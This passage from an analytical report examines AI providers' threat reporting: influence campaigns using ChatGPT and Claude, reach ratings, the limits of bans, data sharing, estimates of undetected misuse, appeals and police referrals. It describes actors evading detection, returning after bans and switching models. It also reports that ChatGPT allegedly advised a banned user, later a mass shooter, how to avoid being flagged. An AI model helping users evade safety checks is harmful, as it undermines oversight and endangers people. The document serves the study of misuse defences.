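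OpenAI named the campaign about electricity bills "Data Center Bandwagon". The users wrote in Simplified Chinese but posed online as Americans. They also had ChatGPT edit work reports about building credible accounts and avoiding the platforms' detection systems. OpenAI judged that they were likely a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial government clients. This suggests who was paying the company, but it is less clear who chose the subject. A provincial office might have asked for comments on American data centres, or the company might have picked a theme that it expected officials to like.

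A second group of accounts, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons attacking American trade and technology policy. Its users specified that the cartoons show President Trump and never China's leader, Xi Jinping. They also asked for assessments of protests and police incidents in the language of China's public security system. One user called the accounts they ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI concluded that the accounts likely served the Chinese Communist Party's interests, but it could not determine which institution the users belonged to. A police employee and a contractor preparing reports for the police might use the same vocabulary.

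OpenAI had its own interests at stake here, since it depends on data centres and says that a network connected with Tech and Tariffs spread false claims about leaks of ChatGPT users' data. It acknowledges that the debate about data centres is legitimate and that most of the posts it found attracted little or no attention. Its evidence that some critics were fake is irrelevant to whether data centres raise electricity bills.

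Contractors appear in many other cases. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a campaign from Russia that looked like the work of a marketing company. In Kenya, one person had Claude write batches of 50 tweets that praised a minister for stopping an electricity price rise, then used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic thought the campaign was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition but found no evidence that the government was involved.

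Anthropic linked a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to government officials in the United Arab Emirates with high confidence. The campaign used about 300 fake influencer accounts and impersonated a real Swiss organisation. A file of standing instructions named senior Emirati officials as the intended readers of the work. A consultant who hoped to be hired could have written such a file, so Anthropic's high confidence must rest partly on other evidence.

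### How far a campaign spreads

Anthropic and OpenAI both use the Breakout Scale to rate the reach of influence operations. Ben Nimmo published it through the Brookings Institution in 2020 and now investigates such operations for OpenAI. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* explains several of its six categories. Broadly, an operation's rating rises as its content moves between platforms, into the news media and into statements by prominent people.

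| Category | How far the content spreads | Cases the providers placed there |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Tech and Tariffs; the Kenyan tweets |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several | The French network; the Malaysian platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The Burke Institute, at the lower end |
| Four | Mainstream media | Bogus Bylines; the Central African radio operation |
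| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | Dark Clark |
| Six | A policy response, violence or another concrete action | None of the cases in this section |

Dark Clark was the first Category Five operation that OpenAI had disrupted since it began publishing these reports. It qualified because it had likely led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. In Bolivia, for example, the group circulated a fake recording in which a water company employee supposedly said that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government publicly denied this. Category Five seems reasonable because a denial falls short of a change in policy, although the school events in Peru come close to the concrete action that defines Category Six.

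OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported no significant increase in audience due to the company's services. The later Category Five rating covers a whole campaign, so the change from that finding does not necessarily mean that AI has made propaganda much more effective. Human employees produced most of the Social Research Center's articles, and the Russian group used AI mainly to write internal reports, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* (2026). OpenAI thought both October campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before the age of AI.

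The categories also leave room for judgement. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi fake-news operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, though it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. It put the Malaysian platform in Category Two, although that operation also spread content on several platforms without reaching real communities. It put the Central African operation in Category Four partly because of daily broadcasts on a radio station that was itself part of the operation. Broadcasting on an operation's own station differs from persuading an independent newspaper to publish an article, even if the station has a larger audience.

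A single article in the mainstream media can raise a campaign's rating even if few people read it. One of the outlets that published the Iranian group's articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that figure doesn't show how many people opened the articles. The group's social media comments rarely attracted more than a few dozen likes, views or replies.

A provider can't predict reach from the text it sees. In a case linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, OpenAI found that one prompt had produced seven tweets, and it traced six of them to different X accounts. One tweet received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another received 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The gap in followers probably explains most of the difference. Only the platform has full data on who saw the tweets, and view counts don't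 show whether readers believed them.

It can be hard to tell even whether anyone used the material. In the Emirati case, Claude helped write testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic says in its overview of its influence cases that ghost-written testimony was delivered in a live session, but in its account of this case it says it cannot confirm whether any of the testimony reached its intended audience.

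Some campaigns do the most harm to a small number of people. One group, which Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement, used Claude to study about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts and then to impersonate him in conversations with his contacts. The group also compiled profiles of people inside Iran that included their arrest records. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two, yet anyone in Iran who confided in the impersonator could have been in serious danger if the messages had reached the authorities.

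## What bans achieve and how much misuse goes unseen

When Anthropic bans a group like the one that impersonated the Iranian activist, the group loses its Claude accounts but keeps the profiles and messages it has already made. Its members can open new accounts, switch to another company's model, or download a model and run it themselves. A ban therefore mostly delays the group, and how long depends on what its members do next.

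### Return and displacement

If a provider takes d days to detect an actor, and the actor takes r days to return after each ban, the actor has access for this share of the time:

d ÷ (d + r)

If the provider detects an actor after 30 days and the actor returns three days after being banned, the actor has access 91% of the time. The provider could cut this to 50% by detecting the actor within three days or by making each return take 30 days.

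Some actors return quickly after a ban. The platform that relayed biology requests was back within days, and Alibaba already had a second pool of accounts when it lost the first. According to Anthropic, GTG-50020, the criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies, automatically switched to a victim's API keys after stealing them. Banning the criminal's own account at that point would have caused almost no delay.

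After removing the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, Anthropic built automated detection based on the operation's behavior. If actors keep the same habits, this detection reduces d even if they return as fast as before.

Other actors switch to a different model. Zhipu and the biology platform's developer both did this when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them, and a banned customer can do the same. A ban, like a refusal, prevents little harm if the substitute is just as good. The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it.

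Bans probably achieve the most when they come early. Anthropic can sometimes see an influence operation while its members are still choosing targets and writing material, and it says it stopped several before they could build an audience. Most of the content it found attracted little genuine engagement, so some of those operations would probably have failed without a ban.

### Sharing findings

A banned customer who moves to another provider starts with a clean record there unless the first provider shares what it knows. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Such sharing can work, as when a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists several bodies the company works with, including the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI developers), the Tech Coalition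 (whose member companies work against online child abuse), and the American and British governments' AI testing institutes.

Sharing is most developed for images of child sexual abuse. Companies compute a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each uploaded image and compare it with the hashes of known abuse images. They report matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 15,079 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them (84%), and a classifier for new images produced another 2,018. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports for the same six months.

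Companies can also share the detection tools themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI offered a new classifier for abuse images to selected organisations, including the Tech Coalition. In early tests, it flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). This means flagged images were about twice as likely to be abusive, which reduces reviewers' work.

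Hash matching works because the image is illegal and people keep circulating the same file. A request for a quote on magnetometers can't be identified this way. Providers can exchange indicators of compromise, but attackers can change them. A provider may have to send personal data to warn a rival about a particular customer, which requires a legal basis under European law. Rivals also have reason under competition law to be careful about agreeing to refuse the same customer, although exchanging technical signs of an attack is much less risky.

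Providers also have commercial reasons to be cautious about sharing, because a detailed tip can reveal how their detection works or which of their customers had poor security. A common blacklist would spread one company's mistakes to all the others. Sharing the evidence and letting each company decide for itself is safer.

### What threat reports can prove

Providers can report only the misuse they catch, and they catch some kinds more easily than others. If 100 careless and 100 careful actors misuse a model, and the provider catches half of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones, its files will contain 50 careless actors and five careful ones. A reader of those files would conclude that ten out of eleven malicious users are careless, although the real share is half.

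The provider then chooses which cases to publish, and Anthropic's preference for unusual ones weakens its claims about general trends. For example, the company writes that a method of running largely autonomous attacks has spread to every class of actor it investigated, which would be true even if it had found only one case in each class. It also says that AI carried out or coordinated the work in most of the cyber operations it describes, but it chose which operations to describe.

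Missing cases are just as hard to interpret. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models for the report. The models' safeguards, which Anthropic points to, may well be the reason. But Anthropic also had less time to find misuse, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out only in June and the report covers activity disrupted up to August. Capable attackers who did use these models may also have hidden it better.

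Providers also want to look vigilant, and the cases they report can support policies they favour. Outsiders can do little to check for bias when a provider withholds its evidence, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002.

### Estimating what providers miss

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method is called capture-recapture, and a provider could use it to compare two ways of finding malicious actors. Say its own systems find 40 actors, outside tips name 20, and eight are on both lists. The internal systems found eight of the 20 actors that outsiders knew about, or 40%. If they also find 40% of all actors, the total is

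N = (40 × 20) ÷ 8 = 100

The two lists contain 52 different actors, so about 48 of the estimated 100 remain unseen. The estimate is rough because it depends on the small number of actors on both lists. If six actors were on both lists, the estimated total would be 133, and if ten were, it would be 80.

The calculation assumes that an actor on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. Careless actors break this assumption, because both the provider and outsiders find them more easily. Suppose there are really 40 careless actors and 200 careful ones:

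| | Careless (40) | Careful (200) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by internal systems | 30 (75%) | 10 (5%) | 40 |
| Named in outside tips | 10 (25%) | 10 (5%) | 20 |
| Expected on both lists | 7.5 | 0.5 | 8 |

The provider would see the same three numbers as before and again estimate 100 actors, although there are 240. Nearly all the actors it missed would be careful ones.

The estimate can also be too high. If outside tips mostly concern propaganda while the internal systems mostly find malware, few actors will be on both lists even if the provider misses very little. The overlap also shrinks when investigators fail to recognise that two accounts belong to one actor. A case like the Central African radio operation, which the provider found through a tip and then investigated itself, belongs on the internal list only if the provider would have found it without the tip.

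A provider can measure its miss rate more directly by planting test accounts. Testers open accounts and behave like attackers, without telling the investigators which accounts are tests. If the investigators catch 30 out of 50, the detection rate is 60%. If they also find 60 real actors of the same kind, the estimated total is again 100. With only 50 test accounts, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%, which puts the total between about 83 and 130.

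The estimate applies only to actors who behave like the testers. Testers usually imitate methods that investigators already know, and they are unlikely to maintain a convincing cover business for a year. The estimate is therefore more reliable for familiar kinds of misuse than for the careful actors who matter most.

The published tests described earlier do not measure the share of malicious customers that a provider misses in ordinary traffic. Anthropic paid people to attack its weapons classifier, which showed how hard it was to get forbidden answers but not how often the company would have identified the account behind the attempts. Google tested its probe for cyber misuse on prepared prompts.

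A provider can also take crimes that others have solved and check whether it had flagged the culprits' accounts. This method includes people the provider missed completely, but it leaves out crimes that nobody has solved or connected to a model.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

Banned customers can appeal to Anthropic, which publishes the totals every six months. The earlier figures below come from its February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions. The appeal figures for the second half of 2025 come from the blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*.

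| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | about 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans increased almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, while reversals increased about 25-fold. These totals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned accounts faster, or that it started reviewing appeals more generously.

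Anthropic reversed only 0.4% of its latest bans, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate because just 3.5% of banned accounts appealed. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. That is probably far too high, since an honest customer who needs the service has more reason to appeal than someone running thousands of fake accounts. But some honest customers give up, and reviewers can reject a justified appeal. The real number is therefore probably above the 42,000 bans that were reversed, though the published figures can't narrow it much more.

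The totals are also a poor measure of malicious intent. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists grounds for a ban as ordinary as opening an account from an unsupported location, and Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason. The 832 accounts in its study of cyber misuse, which covered a different period, would make up less than 0.01% of the latest total. Most bans are probably for much more ordinary reasons than the cases in threat reports.

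Ban figures also leave out honest users who keep their accounts but get worse answers. These users can't object if they don't know it has happened. In June 2026, after a backlash over Fable 5, Anthropic promised to tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request on national security grounds (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Attackers also learn from the notice that a request has failed, but honest users need it to report mistakes.

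### When to tell the police

A provider needs stronger evidence to contact the police than to ban an account, because it can reverse a wrongful ban but can't undo a police visit or an arrest. Waiting for that evidence can also have terrible consequences. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had banned eight months earlier killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Two were members of her family, and the others were five children and a teacher at the local secondary school.

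OpenAI's automated system detected the account in June 2025, and staff then considered whether to ban it and whether to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that staff had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" required for a police referral. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that the company's leaders overruled some who wanted to contact the police. Edelson is a law firm critical of OpenAI, but TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) also describes an internal debate. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Canadian police confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the shooting.

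It is still not fully clear what the staff had read. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that OpenAI had not given the conversations to the Canadian government at the end of February. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* says that Mother Jones reported in September that the user had discussed attacking a well-known shopping mall. If that is right, she had named a real target, which makes the decision harder to defend. But she attacked a different place eight months later, so the conversations may have contained no sign of the attack she carried out.

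The ban did not end her use of ChatGPT. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, even though it had a system for finding banned users who return. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised her on that account how to avoid being flagged again. A referral would have alerted people who could visit her, although Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, rightly cautions against assuming that it would have prevented the attack.

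OpenAI had already changed its referral rules by the time O'Leary wrote her letter. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI can refer the case. O'Leary said the company would report the June 2025 account under these rules if it discovered the account today. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of returning users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still sets the threshold at "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so the main change is that less explicit evidence can now meet that threshold.

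Lowering the threshold further would mean reporting many more people who would never hurt anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of the 10,000 users flagged for violent conversations will attack someone. If the provider refers the 100 most worrying users to the police and five of them are attackers, it reports 19 harmless people for each attacker. If it then refers the next 900 and three of them are attackers, it reports 299 harmless people for each additional attacker. Society might accept that to stop a school shooting, but the police would have to follow up ten times as many reports. OpenAI has also argued that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person.

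A provider can sometimes tell someone other than the police. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* describes notifying parents when the company deactivates a linked teenager's account over violent threats. This could bring help sooner and with less disruption than a police visit, but only if a parent has linked the accounts and can deal with the situation.

Courts and legislators may set the threshold themselves. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that it should have warned the police, and survivors and victims' families have also sued. Therapists in many American states must act when a patient poses a serious threat to someone. But Bryan Choi, a law professor quoted in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, says current law does not recognise the same special relationship between a chatbot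 and its user. Canada's Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to have protocols for conversations about suicide or violence. It had not become law by 29 September, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, while it received 28 emergency requests for data from governments in the first half of the year. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for referrals and did not say how many led to arrests or charges. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 but has not committed to including those outcomes.

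OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and cites a report on a case in Brazil. It had told the FBI about a farmer who allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI passed this to the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators could not see whether he had raised the idea of violence himself or was responding to ChatGPT.
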